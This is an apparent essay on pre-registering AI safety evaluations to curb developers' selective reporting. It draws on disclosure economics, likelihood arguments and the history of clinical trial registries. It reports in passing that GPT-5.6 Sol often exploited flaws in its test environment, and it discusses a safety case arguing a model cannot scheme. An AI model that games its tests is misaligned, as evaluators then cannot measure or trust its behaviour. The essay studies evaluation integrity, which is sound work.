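# Pre-registering AI safety evaluations to prevent selective reporting

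## What are pre-registration and selective presentation of safety evidence?

Pre-registration means filing a dated plan for a test before anyone knows the result. The testers write down what they will measure, how they will measure it and how they will judge the outcome. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics use it to guard against selective presentation, which means showing favourable evidence as if it were all the evidence. Several groups now propose it for safety tests of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The companies that build these models also decide which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish.

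Those decisions can change a model's score considerably. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five AI models the same questions with and without answer options to choose from. On questions about social bias, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with the options and 99.2% without them. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 42.1% of the time with the options and 75.0% without them. If a developer ran both formats and published only the higher score each time, every published number would be true, but readers would have no reason to ask about the other format.

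Gringras is an academic who published both sets of figures, so this is not an example of selective reporting by a developer. Some of the gap between the formats may come from the marking, because a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models behave better without answer options. Still, the choice of format changed which model came first on sycophancy, with GPT-5.2 leading in multiple-choice form and Opus 4.6 in open-ended form.

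### What a reader of a safety case can see

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a common test of hacking skill in which the model has to find a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer system. A threshold is the result or capability level that triggers a stated conclusion or action, such as requiring the developer to add safeguards before release. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability, for example by rewriting the prompts, giving the model tools such as web access, allowing more attempts, training it further on similar tasks or breaking through its safeguards. The Institute, a government body that tests models professionally, says it is still far from being able to claim that it draws out a model's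 full ability.

Developers present the results in two kinds of document. A system card, published with a model, describes the model's tests and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also repeats safety engineers' warning about "paper safety", where the case is a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

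Developers decide what goes into their system cards and safety cases. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, who propose a protocol for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*, found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contained very little on why the developers had picked the reported benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or whether they had run others and left them out. Safety cases are further limited because their writers set out to demonstrate safety rather than to find out whether the system is safe. Outside review helps with part of this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers found important gaps in Google DeepMind's case that its model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. But a reviewer who has only the document can check only the reasoning and evidence in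 it, and can't tell whether six good results came from six tests or sixty.

### Where selection can enter

There are at least seven points at which a developer can tilt the picture, deliberately or not.

- The choice of tests. Testing a dangerous ability directly is often too risky, so developers use safer stand-ins, and some stand-ins are gentler than others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the worry that confirmation bias could steer a developer towards hacking tasks on which the ability is less likely to show. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) therefore includes a public, dated plan with the criteria for including and excluding tasks.
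- The model version. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, want developers to say exactly which version they tested and which safeguards were on. Early snapshots are often less capable than the released model. And a model that refuses every question about pathogens will score close to zero on pathogen knowledge, although the knowledge is still there for anyone who gets past the refusals.
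- The effort. One attempt with a plain prompt shows less than fifty attempts with web search and a calculator. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single elicitation techniques raised benchmark scores enough to rival much larger models.
- The measure or the subgroup. Gringras also ran the sycophancy questions through software that splits a question into parts and merges the answers. The average across models hardly moved (up 0.4 percentage points), yet Opus 4.6 had dropped by 16.8 points and Meta's Llama 4 had gained 18.8. Someone who quotes only the average hides both.
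- The pass mark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases of April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI rated it "High" under its own policy and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in 6 of 10 runs and crossed no formal line, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A developer that does have a threshold can still set it after seeing the score.
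- The runs. METR (2026), a third-party evaluator (an organisation other than the developer that tests the model), estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can finish half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In many runs the model exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task. Counting those runs as failures gave 11.3 hours, dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three and considered none of them a robust measurement.
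- The wording. Testers who see no dangerous answer in 300 independent attempts can say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1%. "The model does not give dangerous answers" is a much bigger claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers publish the claim that the data support in place of the raw observation.

Researchers make most of these choices for innocent reasons, such as a broken prompt, a crashed run, or a better measure that someone thinks of halfway through. The problem is the number of choices. Gringras listed 29 analytic choices for a single study, and even two options for each would allow more than 500 million combinations. Most of those would make little difference, but a reader who sees one result cannot tell whether it is typical. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore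 proposes that reviewers check how many configurations the researchers tried and whether they had fixed the model and the prompts in advance.

### Filing a plan, reporting the results, publishing them

People often use "pre-registration" loosely for three different duties, and a developer can fulfil any one of them without the other two.

Filing a plan means recording it, with a date that nobody can alter, before testing starts. Scientists usually upload their hypotheses, methods and intended analysis to a public repository such as the Open Science Framework, and link to that record from the finished paper. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), this lets reviewers tell a prediction from a "postdiction", an explanation that the researcher came up with after seeing the data. Researchers may still depart from the plan or explore the data freely, so long as they disclose each deviation, meaning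 any difference between the registered plan and what they did or reported. Filing can also be private. Carro and colleagues leave that choice to the evaluator, and the AI Security Institute files its plans internally. Its staff write and approve the methods and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. The Institute calls this preregistration, but its stated aims are clarity, speed and quality control under tight deadlines, and it leaves the final prompts and settings open.

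Results reporting is the duty to submit the outcome of every registered test, favourable or not, to a registry. A registry is the body or database that holds the dated plans and, later, their results. Results reporting is the last step in the protocol by Carro and colleagues, in which evaluators submit a final report and explain any deviations from their plan.

Publishing results means making them public, and a developer can report in full without doing so. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details of biological tests are too hazardous to publish. They suggest that the developer give these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the published document. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as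 a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. For this reason, METR says the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

The table sets the seven points of selection against the first two duties.

| Point of selection | On file before the test | Visible once all results are in |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | List of tests and reasons for leaving others out | A listed test with no result |
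| Model version | Named version, or a rule for choosing it | A substituted version |
| Effort | Minimum attempts, tools and time | Effort below the stated minimum |
| Measure or subgroup | One main measure and the planned breakdowns | Outcome switching: a different main measure from the registered one |
| Pass mark | Score and what follows from it | A moved pass mark |
| Runs | Number of runs and rules for excluding any | Missing runs, or exclusions outside the rules |
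| Wording | The claim that each possible result would support | A claim larger than the registered one |

Everything in the right-hand column depends on somebody comparing the plan with the results. If a plan is on file but no results follow, the registry shows that something is missing, but not what. If there are results but no plan, readers can't know that the results are complete, even if the developer honestly reported everything, or that the developer set the pass mark before seeing the score. Publication matters most for checking wording, because it lets outsiders compare the developer's public claims with the numbers. On its own, though, publication provides roughly what a system card already does, which is the results the developer chose to show.

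A test that a developer never planned or ran will not appear in either record, although outside experts can notice its absence if the plan is public. The comparison also will not expose a weak test that the developer registered and ran exactly as described.

### Which result counts as favourable

Weak tests matter more in AI safety evaluations than the comparison with medicine might suggest. A developer that tests for a dangerous ability hopes to find nothing, and a weak test makes that result more likely. A drug company that tests whether its product works hopes to find an effect, and much of the extensive selection in drug trials has consisted of presenting the trials and measures in which one appeared.

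If a drug trial is too small, or patients forget their pills, a real benefit may not show up, and the company loses. Similar carelessness in a test for dangerous abilities helps the developer, because a broken tool or a short time limit lowers the score and makes the model look safer. Too few attempts can have the same effect: a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 35% of the time. DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme relied in part on stand-in tasks for stealth and for awareness of its own situation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recounts that Barrett and colleagues weighed this evidence and found that it only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the abilities in question.

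A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test would have detected that ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that failure on a very easy test of a skill is good evidence that the skill is absent, while failure on a hard test is much weaker evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes that developers register the rate of harmful behaviour their test can detect. Gringras fixed a margin of two percentage points in advance and called two set-ups equivalent only if the whole range of uncertainty about the difference fell within it. This rule distinguishes evidence that there is no harm from a lack of evidence of harm.

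Drug companies and AI developers both run some tests in which they hope to find nothing and others in which they hope for a strong result. Drug companies hope to find no side effects when they test for them, and McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. AI developers want high scores on many tests, such as those for resistance to bias or sycophancy, so they are tempted to try several versions and show the best.

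The same number can be good news for one audience and bad news for another. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. A developer arguing that the model is too weak to automate AI research would want the first figure, and a sales team would want the second. If a plan fixes the test but not the claim it is meant to support, the developer could use either.

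## How does committing in advance change what a test result is worth?

Suppose a developer asks its model 100 risky questions and counts the result as a pass if the model gives at most 2 bad answers. If the answers are independent, a model that gives bad answers 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing. A model that gives them 5% of the time still has about a 12% chance.

A pass is therefore about 7.8 times as likely with the 1% model as with the 5% model. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. A reader who doesn't know which of the two models the developer has can multiply their starting odds by it. If they thought the two equally likely, they should now put the odds at 7.8 to 1, or about 89% confidence, that it's the 1% model.

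That is only right if the developer ran the test once. Suppose it ran the test several times with fresh questions, published one pass and kept quiet about the rest. If a single run passes with probability p, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of having at least one pass to publish is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Runs, of which the developer publishes one pass | 5% model has a pass to show | 1% model has a pass to show | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that it's the 1% model, starting from 50% |
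|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 92% | 7.8 | 89% |
| 2 | 22% | 99% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 47% | almost 100% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 10 | 72% | almost 100% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 20 | 92% | almost 100% | 1.1 | 52% |

With ten runs, the published pass is real but very weak evidence. A reader who assumes there was only one run will still be 89% confident.

Readers would have learned far more from the full record. If the developer reports one pass and nine failures, readers can compare how often each model would produce that record. The 5% model would do so about 38% of the time, and the 1% model about once in a billion times. Adding the nine missing results therefore turns evidence for the safer model into evidence against it.

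### When the tries are not independent

The table assumes that runs are independent, but real runs often aren't. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026), which introduces a programming language that counts an analyst's comparisons, gives the limits for false positives in statistical tests that depend on each other. The same limits apply here. The chance of at least one pass can lie anywhere between p and k times p (or 100%, if that is lower), so for ten runs of the 5% model it can be anywhere from 12% to 100%.

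At the bottom of that range, the developer asks the same questions with settings that make the model give identical answers each time, so ten runs give no better chance of a pass than one. If the runs fall into two groups of five, and runs within a group always agree, the developer effectively has two tries and a 22% chance of a pass. Small changes to a prompt probably leave the results fairly similar, so the table probably overstates the damage.

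But a developer that tries different formats may find an easier test rather than a lucky run. Suppose a model gives bad answers 5% of the time to open-ended questions and 1% of the time to multiple-choice ones. A developer that runs both tests and publishes the better result can report a pass about 93% of the time. Anyone who repeats the multiple-choice test will usually get a pass too, because that test is easier for the model. The gaps Gringras measured between formats on sycophancy were much bigger than four percentage points.

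A developer can also get much of the benefit of hidden runs from a single run. Say the model gives 4 bad answers, and the staff review them and drop two questions as ambiguous. They may well be right about the questions, but if they would have reviewed them only after a fail, and would usually have found two to drop, the real pass mark was 4. The 5% model meets that mark about 44% of the time, so the reader's confidence should be about 70% instead of 89%. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". Abuah explains that analysts can do this in good faith, running what looks like a single test when different data would have led them to run a different one.

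### Why readers can't just treat silence as bad news

According to a well-known argument in economics, selective reporting should be self-defeating. If buyers expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable, the seller gains nothing by withholding it. The argument goes back to Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*.

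Suppose ten developers have each run the test once and got 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 bad answers. Readers know that every developer has a result and that nobody can fake one. If all ten stay silent, readers assume the average, 4.5. The developers with 0 to 4 bad answers look better than that, so they publish. Readers now know that the silent ones have between 5 and 9, with an average of 7, so the developers with 5 and 6 publish as well. The average among the rest is now 8, so the one with 7 publishes, and then the one with 8. Only the developer with 9 is still silent, so readers can work out its result too. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked for AI safety tests, nobody would need a registry.

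This argument fails once readers aren't sure that there is a result to withhold, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Add ten developers that never ran the test, or whose test broke, and assume that their models are average too. The developers with 0 to 5 bad answers still publish, but those with 6 to 9 stay silent, and readers can't tell them from the untested ones. Readers will estimate about 5.4 bad answers for any silent developer, so the developer with 6 has no reason to publish and the one with 9 looks much better than it is. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe the same effect with a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and says nothing about low quality, and buyers can't tell that silence from an inconclusive test.

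Readers of a system card are in much the same position, because they don't know how many tests the developer ran.

Uncertainty of this kind can also affect which test a developer designs. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) models a sender (here, the developer) whose testing only sometimes produces evidence and who can pretend that it produced none. When evidence is unlikely enough, the sender's best choice is a pass/fail test. In our example, a bare "pass" would hide the difference between a single run with no bad answers, which favours the 1% model by about 62 to 1, and a run with 2, which favours it by only 2.3 to 1.

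Unravelling also depends on sceptical readers. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, ran an experiment in which senders chose which evidence to show receivers. This selection often distorted communication more than holding evidence back did, and some receivers partly ignored that the evidence had been selected. These receivers were taking part in an experiment about disclosure, so I wouldn't expect a busy reader of a safety document to do better.

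Hidden testing does less harm in some models. In *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, Henry (2009) models a sender who alone knows how much research it has done. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing what they do, the sender does more research than it would if observed, and discloses all of it. The extra research can benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure can leave society worse off. In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) models a tester who checks a product's safety for a decision-maker with stricter standards. The tester gains from hiding the tests only if the decision-maker already leans towards keeping the product, and in some of those cases the decision-maker gains too.

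These results give reason to worry that mandatory reporting could discourage testing, but they are weaker as a defence of the current arrangement. Henry's result, for example, depends on readers working out how much research a sender in that position would do, and the public has little idea what a safety test costs a developer or how many tests a developer would normally run.

### What registration adds

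A registered plan gives readers the number of tests and the rule for judging them. This also helps an honest developer, which otherwise couldn't prove that it ran the test only once. Suppose a developer ran the test once, but readers think it just as likely that it ran the test ten times. They should be about 70% confident after a pass. If a registry shows one run with a pass mark of 2, and readers trust the registry, they can go back to 89%.

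*Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) works out what a reader should ask for. (A pre-analysis plan is what economists call a registered plan for analysing data.) In its model, an analyst always wants a "yes" and a decision-maker wants the right answer, as with a drug company and a regulator. The analyst can hide results but can't lie about the ones it shows. The decision-maker doesn't know which results exist, because some experiments may not have been completed. This gives the analyst "plausible deniability". If the decision-maker knew which results existed, it could turn down anyone who withheld some.

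Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with an experiment at up to ten sites. Each site has a 50% to 90% chance of producing data, and the treatment has no effect. The statistical test should give a false positive 5% of the time. If the analyst picks the best combination of sites and the decision-maker trusts whatever the analyst reports, the test gives a false positive close to half the time.

The decision-maker could insist on seeing all ten sites. That stops the cherry-picking, but at least one site nearly always fails to produce data, so even a treatment that works would hardly ever get approval. The decision-maker could instead name a few sites and ignore the others. That works better, but it involves guessing which sites will produce data, and the analyst has a better idea of that. The best arrangement is for the analyst to name the sites before seeing any data, and for the decision-maker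 to hold the analyst to that list.

Their general result for hypothesis tests is similar. The analyst may register any test that would be valid if all the data came in. If any of that data is then missing, the decision-maker assumes it would have been as bad as possible.

For an AI developer, that might mean registering three runs and promising that the model will pass all of them. The 1% model passes all three about 78% of the time and the 5% model about 0.2% of the time, so three passes would be very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 470. If one run can go missing without consequences, the developer needs only two passes out of three and the ratio falls to about 25, which is why a missing run has to count as a fail.

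The test must also be valid, which in hypothesis testing usually means limiting the chance of a false positive to 5%. Here, a false positive means that the worse model passes, and with our pass mark of 2 bad answers, that happens 12% of the time. Lowering the mark to 1 reduces this to about 4%, but then the better model passes only 74% of the time. Asking more questions would ease the trade-off.

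Assuming the worst about missing results penalizes people whose experiments fail for innocent reasons. Kasy and Spiess illustrate this with a hypothetical analyst who plans to test two incentives from a study of how to get people to press buttons. If both experiments are certain to go ahead, the best plan has a 52% chance of detecting an effect, averaged over experts' predictions. If one experiment has a 50% chance of going ahead and the other 70%, that chance falls to 32%. A developer whose test environment often breaks would have a similar problem, and would do better to register fewer runs that it can be sure of finishing.

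Kasy and Spiess also show that a plan is unnecessary when the analyst and the decision-maker want the same thing. It is useful when they want different things and the analyst knows something the decision-maker doesn't. A developer judging whether its own product is safe to sell fits that description well.

The model leaves out reputation, reviewers who ask for more results, the work of writing plans, and lying. Lying is the most worrying omission, because a developer that can no longer hide a bad result has more reason to fake a good one. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz makes a related complaint about science. He thinks pre-registration makes it somewhat harder to fish for results but leaves the incentives to do so unchanged.

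### Does the date on a plan matter?

Some researchers think that pre-registration adds nothing to the evidence. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) reject both the strong claim that it solves statistical problems, such as the build-up of false positives over many tests, and the weak claim that it nudges people into thinking harder. In their view, the value of a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the theory, and researchers can register a bad theory as easily as a good one. A strong theory, they argue, tells researchers which comparisons to make, so they no longer face the problem of choosing among many.

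The point about bad theories applies to the example, since registering the 100 questions won't make them harder if they are too easy. I don't think the point about strong theories does, because no theory of AI models requires a tester to use these 100 questions, in this format, with a pass mark of 2 rather than 3. The mathematical psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers makes much the same argument about psychology in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He challenges the critics to name one psychological theory that leaves no room for alternative analyses, and doesn't believe they can.

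A more serious objection comes from the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence data provide about rival hypotheses depends only on how probable the data are under each one. Suppose a developer runs the test once and gets 2 bad answers. That result is 2.3 times as probable with the 1% model as with the 5% model, and it's hard to see how pre-registration could change this.

Wagenmakers agrees that an ideal Bayesian reasoner who had assigned a probability to every hypothesis in advance and then received unbiased data would not need pre-registration. But human readers are not ideal reasoners, and they don't have all the data. He asks how anyone is supposed to update their beliefs on results that somebody has selected to fit a story.

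Suppose the 2 bad answers in the example were the best score from ten runs. The 5% model would produce a best score of exactly 2 about 40% of the time, while the 1% model would do so less than twice in a million, because it would almost certainly have had a run with 0 or 1. The same published score is now evidence that the model is the 5% one, by more than 200,000 to 1. So someone who follows the likelihood principle needs to know the number of runs as much as anyone else does. In a 2016 statement that Wagenmakers quotes, the American Statistical Association similarly said that valid conclusions from p-values require knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran, which ones, and how they chose what to report.

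The main philosophical defence of pre-registration comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing. On her account, a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues that pre-registration lets others judge whether a test was severe.

If the claim is that a model's rate of bad answers is below 5%, a single registered run would catch a model whose true rate is 5% about 88% of the time. Picking the best of ten hidden runs would lower that to 28%, and letting staff drop two awkward answers from a single run whenever they need to would lower it to 56%. In slides answering critics of pre-registration, Lakens (2025) notes that the critics disagree with each other. Some think it is unnecessary because theories determine which comparisons to make, and others oppose it for the opposite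 reason.

The two schools still disagree in some cases. Suppose a developer's model fails a test on its first 100 questions, and the developer adds another 100, reports everything, and claims a pass with 4 bad answers out of 200. On the likelihood principle, this result favours the 1% model by about 5.2 to 1, whether or not the developer had planned 200 questions from the start. On the severe-testing view, the plan matters because the second chance gave the worse model another way to pass. But that only raises its chance of passing from 11.8% to 12.4%, which is tiny compared with the effect of hiding runs.

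I think the critics are right that the date itself makes no difference. It matters whether the results influenced the choice of test, the rule, or the decision to publish. Abuah gives the example of two drug trials that report the same result for a subgroup of patients. One trial reports on patients over 65, whom the researchers could identify from the enrolment records. The other reports on patients who responded to the treatment, whom the researchers could identify only afterwards. A reader can't tell from the published number which kind of subgroup it came from. A dated plan can show that the researchers made their choices before seeing the results. An outside evaluator who sets the pass mark without seeing any scores would offer the same protection without a date.

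The filing date is weaker proof for AI tests than for drug trials, because a developer can try out a test on its own model before filing. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) stresses that pre-registration protects readers only if the data don't exist when the researcher commits. A developer with the 5% model could run ten private tests, file a plan that matches the one pass, and submit the result it already has. If the registry makes the developer rerun the test with fresh questions, a lucky pass will fail to repeat about 88% of the time, but a pass that came from choosing an easier format will usually repeat.

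## Did trial registries and mandatory reporting stop selective reporting in medicine?

Medicine has the longest experience with requiring pre-registration. Journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005, and a 2007 US law requires the results of many trials to be reported as well. Both rules followed discoveries that companies and researchers had left findings out of the journals.

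The most careful count concerns antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the records of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, with what medical journals published about the same 74 trials, which tested 12 drugs on 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, meaning that they showed the drug worked, and journals published 37 of those. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive, and 3 appeared in articles that presented the result as negative or questionable.

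The published articles reported success in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, while the success rate in the FDA's files was 51%. The FDA agreed with about 77% of the successes reported in the articles. The articles also exaggerated the size of the benefit by 32% overall, and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs. All the drugs still did better than a placebo (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*), but by less than doctors had reason to believe.

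The FDA had the full record because companies must register with it every trial they intend to use in an application, specify how they will collect and analyse the data, and later hand over the raw data. The regulator could therefore judge the drugs on all the evidence, while the doctors prescribing them could not. If an AI developer gave a government institute its full record but gave the public only a system card, the public would be in the same position as those doctors.

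Turner, Matthews and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Some researchers defended not publishing. Sparks mentions a trial of low-dose venlafaxine whose researchers said it had helped establish how the drug's effect depends on the dose. They implied that this was useful to regulators but didn't deserve its own article.

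A duty to report results would have revealed the findings behind the 22 missing articles, but readers also need the trial plans to detect the 11 misleading ones. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* extended the comparison to 105 antidepressant trials, 52 of which the FDA considered negative or questionable. Only 25 of those 52 were published in journals. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the researchers left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main measure with a secondary one. Nobody could have identified these ten without the FDA's files. Another five had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked.

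Selective reporting was also common outside antidepressant trials. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan et al., 2004) compared the protocols (detailed plans) of 102 trials, approved by Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995, with the published articles. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. In an average trial, 65% of the harm outcomes and 50% of the benefit outcomes lacked the detail other researchers would need to use them. When asked about unreported outcomes, 86% of the researchers who answered said there were none, despite clear evidence to the contrary.

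Selective reporting in medicine came to public attention through a scandal over paroxetine, an antidepressant from SmithKline Beecham (now GlaxoSmithKline). According to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, the company concealed results showing that the drug did not help adolescents and that it increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A 2001 article on one of the company's trials, Study 329, called the drug effective and generally well tolerated, although paroxetine had done no better than a placebo on either of the protocol's main measures. New York's attorney general sued the company in June 2004. The company settled for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of its trials online.

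### What the rules required

The FDA Modernization Act of 1997 had already created a US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Each entry must give the study's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations, recruitment status, and main and secondary outcomes (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*). The site opened in 2000, but researchers were slow to register trials, and the law did not require them to report results.

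The medical journals gave researchers a stronger reason to register. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before it started. The rule took effect in 2005, and registration rose by 73% within five months that year, according to a follow-up to the antidepressant study (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). The editors could enforce the rule without going to court, because researchers need publications. But the rule covered only the trial's plan, so a company that didn't want an article could still register a trial without reporting the results.

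The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires a trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) to report results. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) explains that the sponsor generally has one year from the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome, to submit tables showing how many patients took part and dropped out, what they were like at the start, the main and secondary outcomes, and any adverse events. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated products with a connection to the United States, apart from the earliest-stage ones. It doesn't regulate trial design, so a sponsor can run a badly designed trial and still comply fully.

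The government took another nine years to issue detailed regulations. The 2016 rule made clear that the duty to report results applies whether or not the product is approved, and National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) confirms that it covers both good and bad results. Otherwise, the trials of a failed drug would be the easiest to leave unreported. The duty effectively came into force for trials with results due after January 2018, according to Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website where Oxford researchers track compliance because the FDA doesn't do so publicly.

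The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to get their plans authorised before a trial begins and to submit a summary of the results within a year of its end. The regulation dates from 2014 but applied only from January 2022, when the EU's new register, the Clinical Trials Information System, opened. Member states set the penalties for breaking the rules.

### Fewer successful heart trials after 2000

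Kaplan and Irvin compared heart disease trials published before and after 2000, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

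Registration could have this effect because a heart trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. Researchers who haven't named a main outcome in advance can build the article around whichever one improved. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have claimed a success, which is close to the earlier rate.

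Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The later trials did not compare drugs with rival treatments more often (64% used a placebo, against 60% earlier). Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and that support ought to have produced more successes. A shortage of good new drugs seemed unlikely, because the FDA had already approved all the treatments. Two explanations were harder to dismiss: ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and NHLBI had become much more involved in designing and running the trials.

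The later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's tables may also have chosen outcomes that were harder to improve, but this doesn't explain much of the fall in the success rate. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a stand-in for illness as their main outcome, such as artery thickness or weight loss, and only 4 of the 25 later ones did. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and the like, 7 of 14 succeeded in the earlier period and 1 of 21 in the later one.

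A bigger weakness is the date of registration. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as pre-registered if it was on ClinicalTrials.gov before its results came out in a journal. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, the year the site opened, and two of those 18 published their results that same year. So most of these researchers can't have registered their trials before starting them, and some may have registered after collecting years of data. They may not have looked at the data, and their protocols may have fixed the main outcome long before. But in that case the protocol, or NHLBI for enforcing it, deserves at least as much credit as the public registry.

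Very large trials also often find no significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of the largest trials in medicine and found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33, or 28%. If the later NHLBI trials were larger than the earlier ones, some decline in positive results was to be expected.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall, and their data can't show that it did. The 12 trials that found a benefit on some other outcome are better evidence about registration, because they show how often researchers could have reported a benefit if they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results. This evidence concerns the duty to file a plan rather than the duty to report results. Missing results can explain little of the fall, since 88% of the large trials in the study were published.

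Developers hope that tests for dangerous AI abilities will find nothing, so if registration had the same effect on these tests as on medical trials, readers would see worrying results more often.

### Newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the antidepressant comparison with four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They counted a trial as transparently reported if its published article agreed with the FDA's verdict. The table gives the average benefit over a placebo in standard deviations, a measure of how much patients' scores vary.

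| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients in the median trial | 147.5 | 439.5 |
| Negative trials transparently reported | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Average benefit in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average benefit in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in the journals | 32% | 21% |

(For the older drugs, the follow-up counts one more negative trial than the 2008 study did, and one more that was transparently reported.)

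Reporting improved, but more than half the negative trials were still unpublished or misleadingly reported. The exaggeration halved in absolute terms, from 0.10 to 0.05, but fell by only a third in relative terms. It disappeared when Turner, Cipriani and colleagues looked only at doses that the FDA had clearly approved. That result offers limited reassurance, because the FDA approves doses that did well in the trials, and companies have little reason to hide those results.

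All eight of the badly reported trials tested two of the four drugs, desvenlafaxine and vilazodone. Five of them were vilazodone trials that never appeared in a journal, and one review called these "astonishingly unfavorable". Companies often have one publication strategy for all of a drug's trials, so the comparison may depend on the decisions of very few people.

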